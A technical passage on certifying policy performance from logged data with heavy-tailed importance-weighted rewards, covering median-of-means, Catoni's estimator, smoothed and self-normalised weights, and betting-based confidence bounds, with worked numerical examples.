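*No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) used median-of-means for systems that learn while acting. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to off-policy evaluation with a method called ROAM, which works from a fixed log. ROAM divides the recorded trajectories into K parts and runs an existing evaluation algorithm on each part to estimate the long-term score that follows from every action in every state. It takes the median of the K estimates for each state and action, then averages these medians over the target policy's starting states and actions.

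Another version, ROAM-MIS, gives each recorded step an importance weight based on how much more often the target policy reaches that state and takes that action, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole episode. The evaluator has to estimate these weights. The error bound has one term for errors in the estimated weights and another that shrinks with n, both multiplied by a moment of the rewards. Taking the median does not reduce the first term. The second is proportional to the largest weight, and the theorem gives only its order of magnitude and so doesn't yield a numerical certificate.

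Zhu and colleagues tested ROAM on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole. They trained a target policy and collected 100 episodes from a logging policy that followed the target policy 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. They added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards and repeated each setting 100 times. ROAM had smaller errors than the standard algorithm, but its advantage shrank as the noise became lighter-tailed. Replacing the median with a mean removed the benefit. Truncation helped, but generally less than the median. A moderate K gave the best accuracy. Overall, Zhu and colleagues report errors 1.5 to 30 times smaller than those of the non-robust algorithms.

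This noise came from Student's t distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so it did not itself pull the median away from the mean. Weighted returns are harder for the method because their heavy tails are on one side. The comparison also measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of a bound. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), which cites this work, says that research on learning from logged decisions had overlooked heavy-tailed weighted rewards.

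Zhu and colleagues also propose using the q-th quantile of the K estimates as a lower bound with confidence 1 − q, if each estimate is unbiased. With q = 0.05, this would be one of the lowest of 24 block estimates. But unbiasedness isn't enough to guarantee that confidence. Suppose the evaluator scores each episode at T = 3 as 1 − w·C, where C is 1 for a failure. Every block average is then an unbiased estimate of the success rate, yet in about a quarter of logs even the lowest of the 24 exceeds the true value of 0.85. Those logs have no failures with large weights and no block with unusually many failures of ordinary weight.

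Scoring w·(1 − C) instead reverses the skew, so the lowest block average is typically about 0.26, well below 0.85. The direction of the skew makes this safe in the example, but the quantile method does not check that direction.

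## Catoni's estimator

The ordinary average is the number θ at which the deviations of the records above and below it balance:

(X₁ − θ) + … + (Xₙ − θ) = 0

One huge return can dominate this sum and pull θ far up. Catoni's estimator keeps the equation but replaces each deviation with a function of it that grows only logarithmically. It uses the whole log at once instead of splitting it into blocks. In the running example, its margin at δ = 0.05 is about a quarter of the standard median-of-means margin.

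### The balance equation

The estimate is the value of θ that solves

Σ ψ(λ(Xᵢ − θ)) = 0

where

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0

ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

ψ(x) is almost equal to x near zero, but ψ(100) is only 8.5. The scale parameter λ determines where this damping begins. Deviations much smaller than 1/λ count almost in full, and larger ones count for a progressively smaller fraction of their size. As λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the ordinary average.

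Catoni proves the same guarantee for any non-decreasing function that lies between −ln(1 − x + x²/2) and ln(1 + x + x²/2). The version above is the widest of these functions and changes the average least. The narrowest reaches ln 2 at x = 1 and stays constant for larger x.

The sum falls as θ rises, so bisection can solve the equation. For the five records 0, 1, 1, 2 and 96, whose average is 20, and λ = 1, the solution lies between 0 and 20, so the first trial value is 10. The sum is negative when θ is too high and positive when it is too low.

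| Trial θ | ψ for the record 96 | ψ for the other four, added up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.24 | −15.67 | −7.43 |
| 5 | 8.35 | −10.19 | −1.84 |
| 2.5 | 8.40 | −4.95 | 3.45 |
| 3.75 | 8.38 | −7.96 | 0.42 |
| 4.375 | 8.36 | −9.15 | −0.78 |

Further steps converge to 3.96. If the largest record were 9,600 instead of 96, the average would rise from 20 to 1,921, but the estimate would rise only to 12.8. But the estimate depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.1, the original five records give 11.5.

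The computation is quick even with weights as large as 125,000, because 30 halvings narrow an interval of that length to about 0.0001. Adding a constant to every return moves the estimate by exactly that constant, which is not true of truncation at a fixed threshold.

### Why the variance is enough

A certificate fails if the estimate exceeds V by more than the margin η. The proof limits the probability of this in five steps:

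1. The product (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) equals 1 + x⁴/4, which is never below 1. It follows that e^ψ(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 for every x, positive or negative.
2. Put x = λ(X − V − η) and average over X. The right-hand side becomes 1 − λη + λ²(σ² + η²)/2, which contains no moment above the second.
3. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y and the records are independent, the exponential of the whole sum, taken at θ = V + η, has an average of at most exp(n[−λη + λ²(σ² + η²)/2]).
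4. If the estimate is above V + η, the sum at V + η is at least zero, so its exponential is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average in step 3.
5. The choice λ = η/(σ² + η²) makes that average smallest, at exp(−nη²/(2(σ² + η²))).

Setting the last expression equal to δ and solving for η gives

η = σ · √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ)))

The certificate is L = θ̂ − η, where θ̂ is the estimate. The same argument with the signs reversed also bounds underestimates, so the two-sided interval θ̂ ± η has an error probability of at most 2δ. The formula requires n to be larger than 2 ln(1/δ), which means at least 6 records at δ = 0.05. If the returns have different variances, as in a log pooled from several logging policies, the same steps work with the average variance.

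The second step depends on the choice of ψ. For the ordinary average, ψ(x) would be x, and the proof would depend on the average of e^(λX), which can be enormous or infinite. At T = 3, a successful episode with three B actions has λ(X − V − η) ≈ 26. Such episodes occur less than once in a million, but with a value of e^26 they alone would contribute about 190,000 to the average. Catoni's function replaces e^26 with about 370, which reduces the contribution to 0.0003.

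### The running example

The table assumes that the evaluator knows the true variance. For comparison, the last column gives the Bernstein bound for the ordinary average, which requires the variance and the largest weight.

| T | σ | Catoni margin, δ = 0.05 | Catoni bound, δ = 0.05 | Catoni bound, δ = 0.001 | Bernstein with known σ, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
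| 2 | 23.3 | 0.57 | 0.28 | vacuous | 0.03 |
| 3 | 117 | 2.9 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

Catoni's margin is almost exactly the first term of Bernstein's, σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), without the second term, b ln(1/δ)/(3n). The second term is only 0.005 at T = 1, so the gain is negligible, but it is 0.25 at T = 2. Certifying a success rate of 0.5 with Catoni's estimator would take about 26,500 episodes at T = 2 and about 670,000 at T = 3.

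If the evaluator replaces σ² with E[w²], calculated from the two policies, the bounds fall slightly, to 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.23 at T = 2.

The damping is also mild at T = 1, where 1/λ is 186 and no return exceeds 50, so the estimate is within about 0.004 of the ordinary average. At T = 3, 1/λ is about 4,800, and a success with weight 125,000 raises the estimate by about 2.8, whereas it would raise the ordinary average by 12.5.

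As with median-of-means, the estimate from a typical log can be below 0.85. At T = 2, about 43% of logs contain no successful episode with two B actions. For those logs, the estimate is about 0.64 and the certificate is only 0.07.

At T = 2 the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues is much better, at 0.53, because it uses the fact that returns are never negative. An evaluator can combine the two methods by choosing a cap in advance and applying Catoni's estimator to the capped returns. Their mean is at most V, and the second moment of the capped weights limits their variance. This gives 0.55 at T = 2 with a cap of about 25, and 0.37 at T = 3 with a cap of about 13, which are small improvements on 0.53 and 0.36. Unlike empirical Bernstein, the combined method requires a limit on the capped second moment.

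### Why the constant cannot be smaller

Catoni shows that the factor √2 is the best possible by using normal distributions with variance σ², which the guarantee has to cover. If two of these have means −η and η, an estimate of zero or more is at least η too high for the first, and an estimate of zero or less is at least η too low for the second. Avoiding both errors requires telling the distributions apart, and no procedure does this better than checking the sign of the ordinary average. So for at least one of the two distributions, any estimator makes the corresponding error at least as often as the ordinary average does.

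For small δ, the normal margin approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), the same as Catoni's. At ordinary confidence levels there is still a gap:

| δ | Catoni margin, in units of σ/√n | Normal margin, in the same units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| 0.001 | 3.72 | 3.09 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.44 | 6.00 |

Shifting the estimate downwards can't avoid this limit. It reduces the margin needed against overestimates but increases the margin needed against underestimates by the same amount, and Catoni shows that the average of the two must be at least the margin for a normal distribution.

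The advantage over the ordinary average appears even in small samples. With 100 records and an error probability of 0.01 on each side, the guaranteed error margin of Catoni's estimator is less than half the ordinary average's worst-case error. The improvement is smaller on milder data. In Catoni's experiments with mixtures of two or three normal distributions and 100 to 2,000 records, the new estimators narrowed confidence intervals by more than 25% in some cases.

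### When the variance is unknown

Median-of-means needs σ only for its margin, but Catoni's estimator also needs it to set λ. For large n, the margin required with any given λ is approximately

λσ²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(nλ)

The first term limits the bias from damping large returns, and the second limits the random error. If the evaluator assumes a standard deviation three times too large, the certificate remains valid, but its margin is three times wider than necessary. If the assumed value is three times too small, the evaluator subtracts only a fifth of the margin that the proof requires, so the proof does not support the stated confidence.

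Using the sample variance can cause this error. At T = 3, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate fails in the same logs as Student's t bound, which are those that contain no failure with a large weight. In these logs, the sample standard deviation of the weighted failures is about 0.85, while the true value is 49. The upper bound is therefore about 0.096, below the true failure rate of 0.15.

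Catoni uses Lepski's method to estimate V without a known upper bound on the variance. The evaluator lists many possible variances, divides δ among them and computes an interval for each. Starting from the largest variance, the evaluator intersects successive intervals and stops before the intersection becomes empty. The estimate is the midpoint of the last nonempty intersection. With high probability, every interval computed from a variance at least as large as the true one contains V, so the estimate can't be far from V.

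This roughly doubles the error, and dividing δ increases it further. If the evaluator knows σ only to within a factor of 100 in either direction, the method guarantees an error of at most 0.39 at T = 1, compared with 0.11 when σ is known. The evaluator can't calculate the 0.39 bound from the log because it depends on the true variance, so the method provides an estimate but not a certificate.

An estimator by Lee and Valiant (2022) avoids the doubling. According to *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026), it achieves an error of σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) without requiring σ as an input, up to a factor that approaches 1 only as ln(1/δ) grows without bound while remaining far smaller than n. Catoni's formula, by contrast, holds exactly at every n above 2 ln(1/δ). Even if the factor were exactly 1, an evaluator would still need an upper bound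 on σ to turn the estimate into a certificate.

An evaluator who knows an upper bound on the kurtosis can calculate a guaranteed interval from the log. Catoni estimates the variance by applying the damping function to the sample variances of small blocks, then uses the estimate to set λ. At T = 1, the true variance is at most about 1.4 times this estimate at 95% confidence, compared with 1.9 times for the ordinary sample variance. The certificate is then about 0.68, only 0.06 below the one for a known variance. At T = 2, the kurtosis is too high for the method to work with a log of 10,000 episodes.

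Evaluators who already have a variance limit may also want to use the log to choose λ, but the guarantee above covers only a λ fixed in advance. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, prove a bound that holds for all values of λ in a given range at once, so the choice can depend on the records. They use it for systems that learn while choosing actions. The bound assumes that the records lie in a known range, but depends on that range only through a logarithm. Its constants are larger, so even if its logarithmic terms were no larger than ln(1/δ), the best margin would be 2.8 times Catoni's.

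### Infinite variance

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Catoni's M-estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*, extend the method to data with a finite moment of order α between 1 and 2. They replace x²/2 in the logarithms with |x|^α/α. The exponential average then depends only on M, the average of |X − V|^α. For large n, their margin is approximately

(2/α) · (2α)^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^((α−1)/α)

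The margin shrinks with n at the same rate as for median-of-means, and no estimator can improve that rate. At T = 3, the moment of order 1.5 gives a margin of about 1.8. This is narrower than the 7.3 from median-of-means with the same moment and the 2.9 from the variance, but still too wide for a success rate.

Chen and colleagues also compare their margin with bounds for the ordinary average on symmetric data with power-law tails. They use 500 records for α = 1.5, 1.8 and 1.9, and 3,000 for α = 1.2. Their estimator does better when δ is small enough, and its advantage grows as α falls.

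Van Parys and Zwart report that Lee and colleagues (2020) and Bhatt and colleagues (2022) independently found a better coefficient than 1/α for the |x|^α term. For α = 1.5, it lowers the constant in front of M^(1/α) · (ln(1/δ)/n)^((α−1)/α) from 1.92 to 1.09. If the large-sample formula were accurate at this sample size, the margin at T = 3 would be about 1.0. Subtracting that from 0.85 would give a negative lower bound, which is still vacuous.

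### Confidence sequences

So far, the guarantee applies to one sample size chosen in advance. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, construct bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, which matters when an evaluator repeatedly checks a growing log. Their one-sided bound after t records is the smallest number m that satisfies

Σ ψ(λᵢ(Xᵢ − m)) ≤ σ² · Σ λᵢ²/2 + ln(1/δ)

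where both sums run over the first t records. Each λᵢ may depend on earlier records but not on later ones or on Xᵢ itself. Bisection works here too.

The proof uses the running product of the terms exp(ψ(λᵢ(Xᵢ − V)) − λᵢ²σ²/2). Given the earlier records, each term has an expected value of at most 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then implies that the probability of the product ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. As long as the product stays below 1/δ, V satisfies the inequality and the bound holds. The records can be dependent, provided that each has mean V and variance at most σ² given the earlier ones.

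The bound is also useful for a single log of fixed size, because it gives L directly, with no need to subtract a margin from an estimate. With a constant λ chosen for 10,000 records, the bound is also about 0.74 at T = 1.

In one simulation, Wang and Ramdas drew up to 800 records from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose third moment is infinite. They tracked the share of runs in which at least one interval so far had missed the true mean. With Catoni's fixed-sample interval, this share soon rose above the nominal 5%, and in theory it keeps rising as the log grows. It stayed below 5% with the confidence sequence.

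Despite this protection, the sequence was only slightly wider than the fixed-sample interval in tests on heavy-tailed data, and on normal data it was about as narrow as the best sequences that assume light tails. Dividing δ among all sample sizes is simpler but much less efficient. In one example, it needed 880 records before its lower bound rose above zero, whereas the Catoni-style sequence needed 246.

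A version with the best possible long-run rate did not help within 10,000 records because its constants are larger. The simulations also used the true variance and drew from a t distribution, which is symmetric, unlike weighted returns. Skewness cannot invalidate the guarantee, but it could change how tight the bounds are on a real log.

### How close the estimate is to normal

An analyst might prefer a normal interval around Catoni's estimate because the guaranteed margin at δ = 0.05 is about 1.5 times the normal one. Cai, Li and Xu (2026) prove in *Berry–Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* that, for large n, the estimate is approximately normal whenever the variance is finite. However, when the data are skewed, damping affects the two tails differently and shifts the centre of the estimate's distribution away from the true mean.

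They bound this shift by about λσ². With the λ from Catoni's guarantee, the bound is as large as the whole margin, which is 0.11 at T = 1. The actual shift in the running example is much smaller, at about 0.004 for T = 1, 0.05 for T = 2 and 0.09 for T = 3. They also show that a normal interval centred on V is asymptotically valid if λ shrinks faster than 1/√n. A smaller λ also brings the estimator closer to the ordinary average.

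Cai and colleagues also analyse a version that uses the sample standard deviation instead of σ. The error of its normal approximation is at most an unspecified constant times the sum of three terms: one that reflects the shift, the share of the variance that comes from deviations larger than σ√n, and a scaled third moment of the smaller deviations.

At T = 1, the third-moment term is 0.107, more than twice the error probability of 0.05. At T = 3, successful episodes with three B actions exceed the threshold of σ√n = 11,700 and account for 97% of the variance, so the theorem allows a coverage error of at least 0.97 times the constant. The evaluator would also need to know the distribution to calculate these terms, so they can't use the theorem to certify a normal interval, although it explains when such intervals become accurate.

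### The best possible error rate

Catoni chose the logarithmic limits on ψ because they made the proof work, which leaves open whether some other kind of estimator could do better. Van Parys and Zwart answer this for a fixed margin Δ. They ask how quickly the probability of an error larger than Δ can fall as n grows, for the worst distribution with variance at most σ². Their best estimator satisfies

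Pr(θ̂ > V + Δ) ≤ (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2)

at every n, and the same limit holds for errors in the other direction. No estimator of any kind can achieve a faster exponential rate.

Optimising over all non-decreasing functions ψ gives this estimator. The optimal ψ, like Catoni's, lies between two logarithms of quadratic expressions, but it has two parameters instead of one. For Δ = σ, the best possible error probability falls like e^(−0.347n), while Catoni's function with its original tuning achieves e^(−0.288n) and his proof guarantees e^(−0.25n).

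Setting the new error bound equal to δ gives the margin

Δ = σ · √(δ^(−2/n) − 1)

The improvement is negligible for long logs (less than 0.1% for 10,000 records) but larger for very small samples. With ten records and δ = 0.05, the new margin is 0.91σ and Catoni's is 1.22σ. With five records, the new formula gives a margin of 1.52σ, while Catoni's gives none.

The proof that no estimator can do better compares two distributions with means Δ and −Δ. Both take only the values ±√(σ² + Δ²), so when Δ is small they are like two coins with slight, opposite biases. This worst case is not heavy-tailed, so an evaluator who knows the variance can allow for heavy tails without worsening the worst-case exponential rate.

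When the variance is infinite, van Parys and Zwart prove that the constants found by Lee and colleagues and by Bhatt and colleagues are also the best possible in the limit of small δ. The hardest distributions in this case have a third possible value, zero, which occurs in most records. The previously known lower bound on the constant was 1. For α = 1.5, the proof raises it to 1.09, which matches the constant already found.

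These limits apply to estimators that use only a bound on the variance or a lower-order moment, but not to the capped bound, which also relies on returns never being negative.

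## Smoothed weights, self-normalisation and betting bounds

Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator work on any list of numbers, but weighted returns have more structure. The evaluator knows every weight, no weight is negative, and under overlap the weights average to one. Several methods use these facts to improve the estimate, and some also improve the certificate.

### Shrinking the weights smoothly

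Instead of capping only the largest weights, Metelli and colleagues pull every weight towards 1, the average weight. Their general correction is a power mean of w and 1:

((1 − λ)·wˢ + λ)^(1/s)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the correction. With s = 1 the result is an ordinary average of w and 1, which leaves the tail as heavy as before. Any negative s puts a ceiling on the weights. Most of their analysis uses s = −1, the harmonic correction:

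w_λ = w / (1 − λ + λw)

No corrected weight can exceed 1/λ, and every weight stays at 1 if the two policies are identical. The correction is also differentiable, which matters for training a policy on the estimate but not for certifying a finished one.

For scores of size at most 1, the bias is at most λ·E[w²] and the variance at most E[w²]/n. Metelli and colleagues balance bias against random error by setting

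λ = √(2 ln(1/δ) / (3n·E[w²]))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate then exceeds V by at most

(2 + √3) · √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ) / (3n))

This is a sub-Gaussian error, with E[w²] in place of the variance. At T = 1, λ is 0.0028, and smoothing reduces a weight of 50 to 43.9. The estimate averages 0.80 and the margin is 0.27, so the lower bound is 0.53.

For non-negative scores, most of the allowance for bias is unnecessary. Shrinkage lowers the weights above 1, which is safe. It also raises those below 1, but this can add only about λ/4 to the mean, or 0.0007 here. Dropping the rest of the allowance and applying Bernstein's inequality to the non-negative corrected returns gives a usable certificate of 0.64, but Catoni's estimator gives 0.73 from the same knowledge of E[w²]. At T = 2 and T = 3, the published margins are 1.3 and 6.7.

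Metelli and colleagues also propose choosing λ from the log when E[w²] is unknown. They solve

λ² · (average squared corrected weight) = 2 ln(1/δ) / (3n)

where the average uses a stronger correction, with λ·n^(1/4) in place of λ. The resulting guarantee requires a finite third moment of the weights and a log larger than some minimum, which depends on that moment. At T = 3 the third moment is about 2 billion. A typical log with three two-B episodes gives λ ≈ 0.023, about 200 times the value that the true second moment would give. The margin in the theorem still contains the true E[w²], so tuning λ from the data produces an estimate without a certificate.

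In their 2025 article, Metelli and colleagues extend the analysis to other values of s and prove a limit that applies to every off-policy estimator. For some pair of policies and some score of size at most 1, the error is, with probability at least δ, at least

√(E[w²] ln(1/δ) / (6n))

provided that δ is below 1/4, E[w²] is at least 3 and n is at least ln(1/δ). With the second moment from T = 1 this is 0.036, about a seventh of the published harmonic margin. The proof compares two cases, like the earlier one for general means, but here they have the same policies and differ only in whether the rare action scores well or badly. An evaluator who knows every weight exactly therefore faces the same limit. As before, a lower bound on non-negative scores can still do better.

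Kuzborskij and colleagues use another smooth correction as a baseline, adding λ to the logging probability so that the weight becomes π/(π₀ + λ). This never exceeds the original weight, so for non-negative scores the argument for capped returns applies unchanged, with 1/λ as the largest value. Their default, λ = 1/√n, does not depend on the logging policy, so it can discard a lot of value. For 10,000 records, λ is 0.01, the same as the logging probability of B, so B's weight falls from 50 to 25. The estimate at T = 1 drops to 0.63 and the certificate to 0.49.

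### The log-sum-exponential estimator

The method in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* leaves the weights alone and changes how the returns are averaged. With a tuning parameter κ > 0, the estimate is

−(1/κ) · ln( (1/n) Σ exp(−κXᵢ) )

As κ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the ordinary average. For larger κ it is lower, because exp(−κX) is almost zero for a large return, so increasing that return further barely changes the estimate. With κ = 0.015 and 10,000 records, a single return can raise the estimate by only about 0.007, however large it is.

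Behnamnia and co-authors bound the bias and variance of this estimator. They also bound the regret of a policy learned with it, the performance gap between that policy and the best one. If the weighted returns have a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for ε between 0 and 1, the regret shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)). In experiments on both evaluation and learning, the estimator outperformed plain reweighting, with lower variance and more resistance to heavy tails.

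These results concern accuracy, but a certificate is also possible when returns are non-negative. The values exp(−κXᵢ) then lie between 0 and 1, so the empirical Bernstein inequality gives an upper limit u on their mean. By Jensen's inequality, −ln(u)/κ is a valid lower bound on V. This bound requires κ to be fixed in advance, but it does not require a variance or a largest weight. At T = 1 with κ = 0.015, it is 0.58, while capping the returns as Thomas and colleagues do gives 0.68.

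### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalised estimator is

Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the recorded scores, so if the scores are between 0 and 1, the estimate is too. It also removes one source of noise, because the numerator and denominator both rise when a log happens to contain too many B episodes. At T = 1 the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.018, compared with 0.046 for the plain weighted average.

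However, self-normalisation introduces a bias that can go in either direction. Suppose again that the system fails in every episode with two or more B actions, so V is 0.425 at T = 3. In the one log in twenty without such an episode, the self-normalised estimate is about 0.85, because dividing by the total weight shifts the missing episodes' weight onto those present. The plain average stays near 0.425. Using self-normalisation in effect means assuming that the system performs the same on the part of the target policy's behaviour missing from the log as on the part in it.

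A lower bound has to allow for this. The one proved by Kuzborskij and colleagues has the form

V ≥ B · (estimate − ε) − √(x / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for x ≥ 2, where negative values count as zero. Its three parts handle different errors:

- ε covers the random error of the estimate. It depends on how much the result would change if one record's weight were redrawn from the logging policy.
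- B, which is at most 1, covers the bias. It is close to 1 when the total weight barely varies and no single record dominates it.
- The last term covers the sampling of contexts, through Hoeffding's inequality.

The evaluator calculates ε and B by simulation, drawing new actions from the logging policy at the logged contexts and recomputing the weights. This requires access to the logging policy itself. The evaluator must also control the simulation error, which uses up part of δ.

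The theorem applies only when exactly one action in each context scores 1 and all others score 0, as when a classifier picks a label and learns only whether it was right. The treatment of the bias relies on this condition, because every success in a given context then has the same weight. The condition excludes the running example, where both actions can succeed, and most ratings of chatbot replies.

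Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound within its domain on 100 logs of 10,000 records each, generated from a synthetic problem with an effective sample size of 655. Their bound and three other bounds stayed below the true value in all 100 logs, which shows that all four were conservative. Of the four, theirs was considerably the tightest for error probabilities δ up to 0.1. A fifth bound, based on empirical likelihood and valid only asymptotically, came very close to the true value, but its coverage fell below the stated level for small δ.

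Their bound picked the best of three candidate policies in every trial with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 synthetic records. A simpler bound for the same estimator, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was vacuous in all of those trials and on seven of eight real datasets. At δ = 0.01 every bound was vacuous on two of the eight, so they raised δ to 0.05 for those two. Raising δ after seeing the results does little harm when ranking candidates, but it would invalidate a certificate.

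The comparison did not include the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues. With the weights from T = 1, if A is the only right action in half the contexts and B in the other half, so that V is 0.5, the self-normalised bound is about 0.19 and the capped bound about 0.36. The self-normalised estimate is often excellent, but its certificate covers few problems and can be looser than a simpler one.

### A gambler's wealth as evidence

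Betting bounds start from a claim that the mean return is some number m. A gambler who thinks the mean is higher starts with a wealth of 1. Before each record, the gambler picks a stake λ between 0 and 1/m, and the record then multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(X − m)

Returns are never negative, so the factor is at least 1 − λm and the wealth can't fall below zero. If the true mean is m, the factor averages 1. By Ville's inequality, as in the Catoni-style sequences, the wealth then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the evaluator rejects m once the wealth reaches 20. The lower bound L is the smallest m not rejected, and it exceeds the true mean only if the wealth from betting against the true mean reaches 1/δ.

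Take the claim m = 0.5 at T = 1 and a constant stake of λ = 0.02. Five records might go as follows:

| Record | Return | Factor | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.505 | 1.0001 | 1.000 |
| A, failure | 0 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| A, success | 0.505 | 1.0001 | 0.990 |
| B, success | 50 | 1.99 | 1.970 |
| A, failure | 0 | 0.99 | 1.951 |

Each failure reduces the wealth by 1%, and each success with B almost doubles it. If all outcomes occur in their expected proportions, the wealth reaches 20 after about 680 records, which is enough to reject the claim of 0.5. A claim of 0.8 is much harder to reject, because even the best constant stake would only about double the wealth over 10,000 records.

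The betting bound uses neither a variance nor a largest weight. A return far above any seen before can only make the gambler richer if the bet is that the mean is higher than claimed, but one huge return could wipe out a gambler who bets that it is lower. For an upper bound on harm, the evaluator therefore bets on w·(1 − C), as with capped returns.

The bound is valid for any stakes that depend only on earlier records. Bad stakes make it loose, and the best ones depend on the unknown distribution. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, suggest the rule

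λₜ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (σ̂² · t · ln(1 + t)) )

where σ̂² is the variance of the earlier returns, and a ceiling of between a quarter and three quarters of 1/m limits the stake. If σ̂² were equal to the true variance at T = 1, the stake would be about 0.025 at the 100th record and 0.0018 at the 10,000th. The best constant stake for the whole log is about 0.007. The rule spreads its effort over all sample sizes, so the bound holds whenever the evaluator stops, but it is looser at any one of them.

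Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that the method also works when the logging policy changes as it learns and when contexts drift, if V stays the same. They also give a version with an explicit formula, which is easier to compute, but the betting version was tighter in their experiments.

### Betting on the weights as well

The evaluator also knows that the weights average to one. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, let the gambler bet on this too. The factor becomes

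1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − m)

Against the claim m = 0.8 at T = 1, suitable stakes are λ₂ = 0.01 and λ₁ = −0.0076. A success with B raises the wealth by 12%, and a failure with B lowers it by 38%. With 85% of B episodes succeeding, the gains outweigh the losses once the small changes from A episodes are included, and after 10,000 records in the expected proportions the wealth is about 19. The lower bound is therefore about 0.80, compared with 0.75 from the best constant stake on returns alone. The second bet removes the effect of chance variation in the number of B episodes in the log, much as self-normalisation does, but without the bias of self-normalisation.

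With a negative stake, however, the largest weight matters again. A failure with weight 2,500 would bankrupt the gambler unless λ₁ stays above about −0.0004, so at T = 2 the second bet adds very little.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested both kinds of betting on 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, with weights of up to 100. The two-bet method's coverage approached the nominal 95% from above, which they note is rare for guaranteed bounds. Betting on returns alone was more conservative. Their practical algorithm processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds, while versions that optimised the bets more exactly took roughly three to four and a half hours. Its bounds were nearly as tight as the best of theirs, except in the hardest setting.

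They also propose using the bound before release, in what they call gated deployment. The old policy keeps running while the gambler bets on the difference between the two policies' scores, and the new policy replaces it only when the lower bound on that difference rises above zero. In a digit-recognition task with a true difference of about 0.17, gated deployment took 657 records at 99% confidence. A live comparison took 440, half of them from the untested policy.

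A reward predictor, a model that guesses the score of any action, can reduce the variance further. The evaluator subtracts the predicted score from each recorded one before weighting, then adds back the target policy's average predicted score. The result still averages V but can be negative. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore truncate the prediction so that the result never falls below −k, and the stake must then stay below 1/(m + k). Using a prediction of 0.85 without truncation at a weight of 50 requires k = 42.5. In their simulations, a larger k gave tighter bounds on long logs and looser ones on short logs.

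*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit. Its method bets on a model's performance while choosing which test questions to ask, and the maximum allowed bet is smaller when some questions are very unlikely to be chosen.

### The best bet in hindsight

For a log of fixed size, the evaluator would like to choose the stake after seeing all the records. Ville's inequality does not cover this. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that it is valid nevertheless. Divide each return by the claimed mean, so that xᵢ = Xᵢ/m and the claim is that the xᵢ average at most 1. Their first statistic is

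1 / max Π(1 + t(xᵢ − 1))

where the maximum is over constant stakes t between 0 and 1. If the claim is true, this value is at most δ with probability at most δ, so it is a valid p-value. Wang and Zhao had conjectured this in 2003, and another group proved it independently in 2026.

The proof looks for a way to pay for every rejection. To each record it assigns a non-negative multiplier that depends only on the other records, such that

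δ + Σ (multiplier of i) · (xᵢ − 1)

is at least 1 whenever the test rejects, and never negative. Under the claim each term of the sum averages at most zero, so the whole expression averages at most δ. The probability of rejection can't be larger than that. Unlike a gambler's stakes, the multipliers may depend on later records as well as earlier ones.

If a log's records are 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, the best stake is t = 1, which multiplies the wealth by each record in turn. The final wealth is 2⁴ · 3⁴ = 1,296, so the p-value is 1/1,296, or about 0.0008. If the records are six zeros and two fives, the best stake is 1/16, the final wealth is (15/16)⁶ · (5/4)² ≈ 1.06, and the p-value is 0.94.

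The second result is needlessly weak. If records can only be 0 or 5 and have mean 1, each is a 5 with probability 1/5, and the chance of two or more fives among eight records is 0.50. Zhu and Duchi extend this exact binomial calculation to arbitrary non-negative records. They leave out one copy of the largest record, x_max, and plot the product of the remaining factors against t, from −1/(x_max − 1) to 1. The new p-value is the share of the area under this curve to the left of t = 0. When x_max is 1 or less, the p-value is 1.

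Taking the smaller of two p-values normally invalidates the test, but Zhu and Duchi prove that the test remains valid for this pair. Testing every possible m gives a lower bound on V. The table shows the results at δ = 0.05 for logs with roughly the expected number of each kind of episode.

| T | Successful episodes with B in the log | Capped returns | Best bet in hindsight | Generalised binomial |
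|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 168 with one B, 1 with two | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 250 with one B, 3 with two | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

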